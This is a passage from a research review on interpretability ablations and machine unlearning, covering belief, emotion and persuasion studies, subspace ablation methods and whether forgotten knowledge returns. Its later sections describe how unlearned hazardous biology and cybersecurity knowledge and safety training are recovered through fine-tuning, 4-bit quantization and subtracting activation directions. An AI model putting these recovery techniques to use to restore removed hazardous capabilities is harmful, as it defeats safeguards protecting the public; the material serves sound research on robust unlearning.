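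In a model with 7 billion weights, removing the matching subspace lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0% and on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing the mismatched subspace or a random one of the same size had almost no effect. The result was similar in a second model, although its accuracy before the ablation was only 60% on belief questions and 77% on reality questions.

This is close to a double dissociation, but it is between two kinds of question about the same short text. Both kinds depend on a shared subspace that holds the colour. When the researchers trained a subspace to control answers about beliefs, it controlled answers about reality almost as well. The choice between belief and reality therefore appears to be separate from the model's record of the facts. The task requires only one-word answers about colours and similar properties, so the result may not extend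 to longer stories or to predicting what someone will do.

### Emotions

Several studies have ablated parts of models that help identify emotions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced activations at different depths with zeros or random values and measured how often the model still chose the right emotion label. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) zeroed features linked to particular emotions and counted how many correct answers changed to another emotion. In one 9-billion-weight model, zeroing features from deeper layers generally changed more answers.

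*Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) disabled neurons linked to emotion and to rhetorical style. Disabling them in the top layers did more harm than in the middle or bottom layers, and disabling them in all layers did the most.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) studies the emotion a model expresses rather than its ability to recognise emotion in others. Zeroing the two to four most important neurons in each layer sharply lowered an internal measure of the expressed emotion, and zeroing up to 128 lowered it only a little further.

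These measurements show that the ablated parts influence emotion labels or emotional expression, but not that the damage was selective, because a model that no longer understood the text would also choose the wrong emotion. Asking factual questions of similar difficulty about the same passages would be a useful control.

### Influence without understanding people's goals

A related question is whether a model can influence people well without understanding what they want. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied this without ablation in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They tested o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, in a game where a persuader tries to make a target choose one of three policy proposals.

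The target initially prefers a different proposal, and would choose the third if it knew all the facts. The persuader therefore has to reveal two particular facts and hold back two others, and which facts these are depends on what the target values and already knows. If a persuader reveals n facts at random from the nine available, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

P = (7/9)ⁿ · [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

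The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then revealing both helpful ones. Their product peaks at about 7.5%, when n = 6.

In some games the persuader could see the target's values and knowledge, and in others it had to ask about them. The first target was a bot that answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing and responded only to the facts. The researchers then used people who played the same role, and finally people who followed their own preferences.

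| Target | o3, goals hidden | o3, goals shown | Human persuaders, goals hidden | Human persuaders, goals shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

When goals were hidden, o3 did no better than chance against the bot but persuaded about half of the role-players. It asked the role-players about their knowledge or values an average of only 0.4 times per game. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without planning based on a causal understanding of the other person's mind.

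This does not show that o3 failed to understand people's goals. When it could see the goals, it did much better than human persuaders, so it could evidently use them. It may have struggled against the bot because it was poor at finding out goals, whereas people often volunteered what they wanted. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that poor planning or memory could also explain the failure. But volunteered information cannot explain all of o3's success with people, because the facts it gave them would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of the games with hidden goals. The results with human targets are also uncertain, since each percentage comes from only 18 to 62 games.

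An ablation experiment would need separate measures of influence and understanding. To measure influence, researchers could compare how many people change their choice after talking to the model with how many do so after a neutral conversation. To measure understanding, they could ask the model what each person wants and which of several new options that person would choose. They would also need to show some of the model's arguments to people with opposite goals. If the arguments work less well on these people, the model is still using the original person's goals, even if it can no longer state them.

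One ablation should then reduce understanding to chance and leave influence intact. This alone would be good evidence that influence can survive without understanding, if the arguments worked equally well on people with opposite goals. For a double dissociation, a second ablation should reduce influence and leave understanding intact. Both damaged models should still be able to copy text, track objects through a story and answer factual questions about the conversation, because Wu and colleagues' models lost some of these abilities.

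None of these studies comes close to meeting all the requirements. Moore and colleagues measured influence but did not ablate anything, and the ablation studies did not measure influence on people. Research on deception or other work on persuasion may include an experiment that meets them all, so the question remains open.

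## Can functions be separate when they share the same neurons?

Most of the experiments so far disabled individual neurons, attention heads or weights. Such ablations cannot separate two functions that share all their neurons but occupy different subspaces.

### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons that store a grammar signal g and an arithmetic signal s. The first neuron's activation is g + s and the second's is g − s. Later layers recover g by averaging the two activations, and s by halving their difference. If g is 3 and s is 1, the activations are 4 and 2.

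| Ablation | Activations | Grammar signal | Arithmetic signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| First neuron set to zero | 0, 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Second neuron set to zero | 4, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grammar direction removed | 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Arithmetic direction removed | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

Zeroing either neuron corrupts both signals, but removing a direction eliminates one and leaves the other exactly as it was. To remove a direction, researchers subtract the activation's projection onto it:

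h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the vector of activations, v is a unit vector in the chosen direction, and h · v measures how far h extends in that direction. The grammar direction is (1, 1)/√2, because a change in g moves both neurons equally. The projection of (4, 2) onto it is (3, 3), and subtracting that leaves (1, −1). To remove a whole subspace, researchers subtract the projections onto several mutually perpendicular directions that span it.

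### Does the model use what it encodes?

Researchers first removed directions from language models to test whether the models use the information they encode. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore removed the information and measured how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to detect the information, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%.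 Removing information about where phrases begin did not lower accuracy, although a probe had identified these places 85% of the time. BERT encoded phrase boundaries at the layer tested but evidently did not need them there to predict words.

The repeated removals can delete much more than the intended property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with three properties, and for two of them the random removals did more damage than the targeted ones. With detailed parts of speech, 765 targeted projections lowered accuracy to 15%, but 765 random ones lowered it to 5%. A method based on the average activation for each part of speech needed only 45 projections and lowered accuracy to 65%, compared with 94% for 45 random projections. BERT therefore does use the information, but much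 of the earlier damage had other causes.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. Its method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the property, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and μ is the average activation. When the researchers erased parts of speech from every layer of a model with 7 billion weights, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Random erasure left the error at 0.69. An older method raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency (2.90). That method would have greatly exaggerated the importance of parts of speech.

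*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that after this kind of erasure, nonlinear classifiers may still recover a property that no linear classifier can detect. Removing an estimated subspace can leave even linear information behind. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed directions that indicated which language a text was in. In three of the models tested, the accuracy of a classifier trained before the removal fell to between 24% and 36%, but a linear classifier trained afterwards could still identify the language. Because the weights of a network's later layers also stay fixed during an ablation, those layers may likewise be unable to use information that is still in the activations.

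### From neurons to rotated and skewed directions

Saha and colleagues removed subspaces to test whether two functions are separate. They multiply a layer's activations by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

The first two blocks are for functions A and B. The third holds everything else, since a layer contains information about more than two functions. To ablate A, the researchers set z_A to zero and use the inverse of Q to turn the blocks back into activations.

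They searched for Q in three families of matrices. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each function must have neurons of its own. An orthogonal matrix can rotate the activations, so each function can use a mixture of all the neurons, as in the example above. The functions' subspaces must still be at right angles to each other. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the activations, so the subspaces can meet at other angles.

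The last family can separate signals that no rotation can. Suppose one neuron carries g + s and the other carries only s. If g is 3 and s is 1, their activations are 4 and 1. Removing g should change (4, 1) to (1, 1), and removing s should change it to (3, 0). These changes are not at right angles, so no rotation allows both. A skewed map allows both because it can first subtract the second activation from the first, which isolates g. Saha and colleagues limited this freedom by bounding the matrix's condition number, which is the ratio of its largest stretch in any direction to its smallest. Each family contains the previous one, so the strictest family that succeeds shows how the network arranges the two functions.

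They tested the method on recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and feed their own activations back in at each step. Each network had 256 units and had learned 11 simple tasks. In one task, it had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. To find Q, the researchers trained it together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B, to minimise

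Loss = L(f_A(z_A), y_A) + L(f_B(z_B), y_B) + λR

where L is the error on a task, y_A and y_B are the correct outputs, and R, weighted by λ, keeps Q within its family. This objective asks only that each block contain enough information for its task. To find out whether the network needed the block, the researchers zeroed it at every step while the network worked through new trials.

They summarised the results with a double-dissociation index:

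DDI = max(0, min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ))

The first two values are the accuracy losses on the two targeted tasks, and the second two are the losses on the tasks that should survive. The index subtracts the larger side effect from the smaller intended effect. In a separate experiment, networks judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy display, with about 87% accuracy on both. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Ablating the colour subspace lowered it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, so the index would be only about 0.37 even if each ablation reduced its target judgement to guesswork and left the other intact.

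For the opposite-direction and stronger-stimulus tasks, the results depended on the units' activation function. Softplus never gives a negative output, while tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1.

| Level | Index with tanh units | Index with softplus units |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by how much their activity varies in each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Best permutation found | 0.08 | between 0.59 and 0.73 |
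| Orthogonal | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Invertible | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, and ablating selected units was enough to produce a double dissociation, in which each task can be impaired without the other. In the tanh networks, only 30% of units varied mainly with one task. An earlier study had found no specialised groups of units in such networks, but rotating the activation space reveals a fairly strong double dissociation.

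The motion and colour networks, which also used tanh, required a still more flexible kind of map. Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero, and only skewed maps separated the tasks. The researchers also found one axis that predicted the strength of the motion well and another that did so for colour. Removing either axis changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, being able to read a signal from a direction did not mean that the network relied on it.

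### Retrieval is weaker evidence than ablation

The abstract of the same study reports that content and style in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, also "dissociate under subspace ablation". But the experiments on these models tested whether similar items were close together within each subspace, not what the model could still do with a subspace disabled.

To find the subspaces for language, Saha and colleagues used sentences paired either with a paraphrase or with a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words. They trained one block to place paraphrases close together and the other to do the same for sentences with matching structure. For each block, the loss was

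Loss = −log[exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s⁻/τ)]

where s⁺ is the similarity between matched sentences, s⁻ the similarity between unmatched ones, and τ a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes them. For images, the pairs showed either the same scene in different artistic styles or different scenes in the same style.

The researchers then looked up each new item's nearest neighbours in each block. In one vision model, with an invertible map, neighbours in the style block shared the item's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with a permutation. Language models showed the same contrast between permutations and the other two kinds of map. In ResNet vision models, even invertible maps separated style poorly.

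These results show that a linear map can sort the information into two blocks, but not that the model uses the blocks for separate computations. To test that, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can still judge texture but no longer recognise objects.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, did test behaviour in language models. They looked for the smallest subspace that was enough for judging whether a short argument was valid, such as "If the desk is cool, then it is pink. The desk is pink. Therefore, the desk is cool." They kept the activations within a candidate subspace and replaced everything else with its average:

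h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

The columns of U are the directions that were kept. U was trained so that keeping only these directions changed the model's next-token predictions as little as possible. A second test did the reverse and removed only these directions.

Accuracy on logical arguments depended on two of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 in a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, and on one dimension at layer 21 in a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. Averaged over the two models, removing these dimensions lowered that accuracy from 99% to 51%, where guessing scores 50%, and largely spared factual knowledge, multiplication and memory for words. Keeping only these dimensions left logic at 99% and reduced the other tasks to chance or below. The effects also held for arguments that used invented words or different wording.

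Kean and Boix-Adsera conclude that the models have a core machinery for logic. But a single direction holds only one number per token, which is enough to store a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" but not to compute it. They also found the separation near the layers where a probe could first decode the verdict almost perfectly. Earlier layers may therefore have done the reasoning, perhaps with parts that many tasks share, and passed on only the result. Both interventions also harmed performance on a task that required several steps of deduction, which suggests that the subspace does not contain a general capacity for logic.

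The verdict does not seem to be merely the choice between "1" and "2", because performance on factual questions with the same two answers held up after the ablation. In the last layer tested in the Qwen model, however, removing the logic subspace ruined performance on factual questions answered with "1" or "2" but not on the same questions answered with "A" or "B". In that layer, the apparent logic subspace largely carried the answer format.

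### Can the map create the separation it reports?

A researcher who tries enough ways of dividing the activations may find one that produces the desired result without reflecting how the network works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the first and third neurons have activation x and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron's activation plus the third's, so it equals x. The first neuron has no connection to the output, so x reaches the output only through the third.

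Now suppose a researcher removes the direction halfway between the first and second neurons. If x is 3, the activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (1.5, −1.5, 3), and the output falls from 3 to 2 × (−1.5) + 3 = 0. The ablation abolishes the function without changing the activation of the third neuron, which performs it. This happens because the ablation sends a signal from the first neuron, which normally doesn't affect the output, through the second neuron's normally dormant connection. To check for this in a real network, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* recommends taking out the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, repeating the experiment, and checking whether the remaining part normally varies between inputs.

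More flexible maps make false matches easier to find. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features. In one of its tests, a more expressive map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that sufficiently complex nonlinear maps can match networks almost perfectly to a proposed algorithm, even when the networks cannot perform the task.

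The training objective can also exaggerate an effect that is partly real. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied activations from one input to another and measured how far the model's answer moved. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, copying only the component along one learned direction, just before the output, moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state. The effects of perpendicular components roughly add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have moved the answer back about two-thirds as far as the learned direction moved it forward. The objective had rewarded ever larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the entire state instead.

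Two of Saha and colleagues' choices could make the separation look stronger than it is. During training, they repeatedly estimated how much the ablations damaged the targeted tasks and kept the version of the map with the highest score, although their objective does not directly reward large losses of accuracy. The figures for invertible maps, 0.47 and 0.70, are also the best across all the subspace sizes and limits they tried.

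Several controls tested versions of this objection. Measuring the ablations on new trials rules out a map that only fits the training examples. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts had an index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers reached 0.010. The index also stayed low, as it should, when the two tasks differed only by an added delay, never exceeding 0.05 even with the best settings.

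The last result is the most convincing, because the search used real answers and had just as much freedom, yet found no separation. Random maps are a weaker control because nobody optimised them, and shuffled answers contain nothing for the search to find. Together, the controls make it unlikely that the search's flexibility alone produced the double dissociations in the recurrent networks, but they do not show how much the search exaggerated them.

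*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) compares removing a bilingual model's own subspaces with two controls, removing random subspaces and removing subspaces from a separately trained model. If the other model's subspaces worked as well as the bilingual model's own, the effect would not depend on how that particular model had arranged its functions.

For vision models, the limit on the transformation was loose. Some maps had condition numbers around 10,000, so they could greatly magnify tiny differences in the original activations. Those differences could then decide which images count as nearest neighbours, even if the model hardly uses them. Random labels produced almost no separation, which shows that the differences are related to content and style, but not that they matter to the model's behaviour.

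Whether two functions are separable therefore depends on the level of description. The tanh network has no separate neurons for the two tasks, but it has fairly separate subspaces. A claim of separability should specify the layer and the kind of map, because success with a permutation is much stronger evidence for separability than success with a skewed map, while failure with a permutation is weaker evidence against it.

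## Does a capability return after it has been ablated or unlearned?

Most ablations last only while the experimenters hold the chosen activations at their replacement values. Unlearning changes the weights and pruning deletes neurons, so either could make a loss permanent. To test this, researchers train or alter the damaged model again and measure what returns. Most of the evidence concerns facts, such as the year of an event. The results are different for skills, such as solving new arithmetic problems, and may differ again for willingness to answer, since a model trained to decline a question may still be able to answer it.

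### Three unlearning methods

Deeb and Roger compared three methods on Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. One of them, gradient difference (see the first section for its loss), trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well, so it acts directly on the model's outputs.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the activations inside the network. It picks a random direction u and trains a few layers so that their activations move towards that direction whenever the model reads text from the forget set:

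Loss(forget) = E[Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

Here h(t) is the vector of activations at token t, c sets the length of the target vector, and E averages over the forget set. A second term keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values. On forget text, the later layers therefore receive much the same meaningless vector whatever the question.

Deeb and Roger also trained the model on wrong answers. They rewrote every wrong option in each multiple-choice question as a plain statement, such as the claim that the World Health Organization was founded in 1949, and trained the model on these statements in the ordinary way.

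Each of the three methods has a setting that controls the tradeoff between forgetting and damage to the rest of the model. The main results come from settings that reduce accuracy on retain questions by at most 5%.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model regains a fact after fine-tuning on that fact, it may have learned it again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, fine-tuned it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. The fine-tuning didn't include those 157 answers, so a model that gives them again must have kept them in its weights.

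The test puts into practice the definition of removal from the first section, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, under which the unlearned weights carry no information about the correct answer Y. Nobody can compute this quantity for billions of weights, but accuracy gives a rough lower limit. If a question has two equally likely answers, someone who is right with probability p has at least 1 − H(p) bits of information about the answer, where

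H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 0 bits at 50% accuracy and about 0.53 bits at 90%. If the 628 retraining facts provide none of this information, it must have come from the unlearned weights.

The researchers also changed the format between the stages. The model unlearned plain statements, but the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. They then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

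Suppose that after retraining, the original model scores 70% on the test facts and the unlearned model scores 63%. The recovery rate is the second score divided by the first, or 90%. Even a model that retained none of the facts would have a recovery rate of about 36%, because guessing among four options gives a score of 25%.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Besides the years, these included facts from MMLU's exam subjects and from a filtered version of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. With MMLU, the researchers retrained the model on some groups of subjects and tested it on another. They reported the best result from several learning rates and training lengths, which slightly favours recovery, and the margin of error was up to 5.5 percentage points, but neither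 is large enough to explain recovery on this scale.

Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the years so strongly that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, the same as guessing. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years, so gentle unlearning does not explain their return either. The unlearning had made the model useless for other purposes without removing most of the facts.

The researchers also checked that their test can detect hidden facts that are known to be present. They taught a model invented names and birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birth years by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birth years and was 82% on other invented ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birth years to 83%.

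The one exception to the high recovery rates occurred when the model had learned the invented birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them by gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The recovery rate stayed below 35% for both methods, though it was again high for RMU. The model's accuracy after either of the two methods must therefore also have been below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse than what a model learns in pretraining. Studies that teach a model new facts in order to unlearn them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be in practice.

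A low recovery rate does not prove that an unlearning method removed the facts. If the method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts would not uncover the others.

### Recovery after training on other text

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that fine-tuning on unrelated information could also undo unlearning. Fine-tuning on five samples from the forget set almost restored a model treated with RMU to its original performance. On the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing gives 25%, fine-tuning brought accuracy to 62.4% for one unlearning method and 47.4% for another.

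In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained unlearned models on text loosely related to the forgotten material. One model again produced harmful information about biological weapons after training on public medical articles. Another reproduced passages from the Harry Potter books word for word after training on general wiki pages about the series. The Harry Potter result is better evidence that the knowledge had survived, because medical articles could teach a model some of the biology it had lost, while summaries of the characters can't teach it the exact wording of a novel.

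In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that an unfair comparison underlies results from the BLUR benchmark, which suggested that text on the same topic revives forgotten knowledge best. BLUR's sets of related and unrelated text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more training steps. BLUR also measured recovery at a single point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the highest score for each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

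Yoon and colleagues then tested whether the form of the sentences mattered more. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, with 20 for each. They fine-tuned a model on all of them and then made it unlearn ten authors. The test asked for the full names of these ten, with questions such as who was born in Kuwait City on a particular date in 1956. Before the test, the researchers fine-tuned the unlearned model on one of two sets. One set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in almost the same words as the test.

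To measure how alike two sentences are, the researchers used

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. For "1948" and "1949", d is 1 and the similarity is 0.75. The questions about different authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors.

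The questions with a similar form, which were about different authors, consistently restored more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term, training on the questions about different authors brought names back within a few steps, even though those questions never mention the forgotten names. Long training on the questions about the same authors restored none, although that set contains the names. For example, it includes the statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but after training on it the model still could not name the author born there.

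Yoon and colleagues found that the names probably returned because of how the forget set was worded. Nearly all the answers begin with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning suppressed this phrase more strongly than the names. Training on other answers with the same opening restored the phrase, and the names then returned. When the researchers paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, no names returned after 50 unlearning steps. Paraphrasing also preserved more of the model's other knowledge. The model's answers about retained authors scored 0.41 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 without paraphrasing.

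The effect may be weaker for ordinary text, which rarely repeats one sentence pattern as closely as TOFU does. The model had also learned the names by fine-tuning. Even so, if a company that fine-tunes models for customers filters out only training data on the forgotten topic, the filter would let through harmless-looking questions that have the right form.

Image classifiers may be able to recover an unlearned class without any real data. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) studied networks that had unlearned one class of image. They generated random points in the space of the network's internal representations and kept those that the final layer classified with the most and the least confidence. They relabelled the uncertain points as the forgotten class, retrained only the final layer, and tested it on real images. The class was still substantially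 recoverable after several unlearning methods. However, only some of these methods allowed greater recovery than in a network that had never seen the class, so part of the recovery may reflect how easily any good image classifier can add a class.

### Recovery without further training

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and this can cancel unlearning. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, and the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so the change disappears. A format with steps of 0.006 would keep them apart. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models with 4-bit weights, which can take only 16 values, tended to recover the forgotten knowledge, while models with 8-bit weights, which can take 256, behaved much like those at full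 precision.

In the same study, compressing a model that had not unlearned anything to 4-bit weights lowered its scores on the target material, from 58.4 to 34.2 on one measure and from 63.9 to 54.4 on another. Compression therefore does not improve a model's memory in general, so if an unlearned model gives more of the forgotten answers after compression, rounding has probably reversed some of the unlearning. A model trained by gradient ascent alone scored 0 on both measures before and after compression. But it also scored 0 on the material it should have kept, so the lack of recovery is not evidence of good unlearning.

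Newer methods seem to withstand rounding better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, although 4-bit weights made the model somewhat worse in general. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that rounding can shift in any direction without bringing the forgotten material back. This method consistently reduced recovery with two ways of rounding to 4 bits. In both cases, the evidence comes from the method's inventors.

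Other experiments put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, divided the work of a feed-forward block into two steps:

M = m · W_V

The coefficients m are the activations of the block's neurons. Each row of W_V is a value vector, the fixed pattern that one neuron adds to the model's running total. Earlier research suggested that value vectors store much of a model's factual knowledge. If unlearning had erased that knowledge, restoring the original value vectors should bring it back.

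Hong and colleagues made two models with about 7 billion weights unlearn ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter. They used gradient difference and a method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in five neighbouring layers, and measured how far the model's predictions returned to the original:

recovery score = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

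The error is the squared difference from the original model's logits, so a score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

| What the researchers restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | above 0.3 in one setting, 0.4 in the other |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at best |

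The first row is good evidence that changes to the value vectors did not cause the forgetting, so any knowledge they held is presumably still there. The high scores in the other rows are harder to interpret because the restored activations come from the original model processing the same question, and by the last layers they may already contain the answer. Recovery from those layers may show only that the unlearned model can still turn an answer into words.

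A better design keeps the forgotten facts out of anything the researchers put back. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained models on facts about the invented authors in one language, then trained them to say "I don't know" about two of those authors. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that had learned the facts in English, this lowered the score on English questions about the two authors from 93 to about 3.

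To reverse the change, the researchers took the model from before unlearning and made a copy unlearn some different authors. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations on English questions about those different authors. This gave a direction g for each layer, which they subtracted from the activations h of the original unlearned model while it answered questions:

h′ = h − α‖h‖g

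α sets the strength of the change. The direction contained no information about the two forgotten authors, yet subtracting it recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in the Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. Random directions of the same size had a much smaller effect. The English direction also restored answers in the other four languages, particularly Chinese, so the suppression did not depend on English wording.

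The percentages are upper limits, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strength and number of layers that gave the best results on the forgotten authors themselves. Computing the direction also required the model from before unlearning, which someone with only the published weights would not have. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* identified directions responsible for unlearning hazardous knowledge, and removing them from the activations similarly restored the knowledge under most of the protections it tested.

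Comparing languages also gave some evidence about where unlearning acts. One model had learned facts about the authors in Turkish and scored 99 on Turkish questions but only 11 on English ones. Unlearning in English still lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, so the model must have linked the English questions to what it had learned in Turkish, even though it could rarely answer them in English. Telling a model to answer in the language in which it had learned the facts also raised its score. For a model taught in English and questioned in German, the gain was 61 points. Activations in the early and middle layers barely changed after unlearning, and most of the change was in the later layers, which produce the words.

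### When only willingness to answer has changed

A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may have lost only its tendency to answer, so Xiang and colleagues' main result could mean that the model became willing to answer again. But they saw the same pattern with gradient ascent and another method, both of which make correct answers less likely without teaching the model to refuse, so willingness is probably not the whole explanation.

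Safety training is the clearest case of lost willingness, since its purpose is to make a model refuse harmful requests. The evidence is mixed on whether it is easier to undo than unlearning. Yoon and colleagues found that it was far more vulnerable to training on sentences of a similar form. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, however, fine-tuning brought the safety-trained model to 57.3% on the biology questions, compared with 62.4% and 47.4% for the two unlearned models, so one unlearning method was no harder to reverse than the safety training.

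A model that declines to answer an open question scores zero, as does a model that has forgotten the answer. Researchers can tell the two apart with a multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, because a model that declines may still assign the highest probability to the correct option.

### The strongest methods of 2026

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the parts of a model's activations that unlearning changes. They computed the principal components of the activations on the forget set. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning by gradient ascent mainly changed these components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in them. It reversed much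 less of the change in the minor components.

In a simplified mathematical model, the researchers derived the share of the change that retraining reverses in component k:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. If c σₖ² T equals 3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of that variance, it reverses only 3%.

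Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the activations' dominant components before calculating the unlearning loss, by subtracting their projections onto the average activation and the leading principal components. Training then acts mainly on what is left. They added this step to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains feed-forward outputs on text to be forgotten to become perpendicular to their original values. They also combined it with an earlier technique from 2025, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant directions from each training update.

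They used Deeb and Roger's test on a slightly newer Llama model with 8 billion weights. The table gives accuracy on the test facts after unlearning and then after retraining on the other facts.

| Facts | Original model | RMU | MLP Breaking | MLP Breaking with CIR | MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7 → 54.6% | 27.3 → 55.8% | 20.2 → 37.2% | 25.9 → 31.6% |
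| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7 → 49.8% | 29.9 → 58.8% | 22.1 → 29.7% | 22.8 → 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0 → 64.3% | 27.0 → 51.5% | 32.7 → 39.4% | 25.9 → 30.9% |

With the full combination, accuracy after retraining stayed within 7 points of guessing. The model's MMLU score hardly changed, going from 65.1% before unlearning to between 63.8% and 64.7% after. RMU alone lowered that score to between 45.5% and 56.8%, and most of the forgotten facts still came back.

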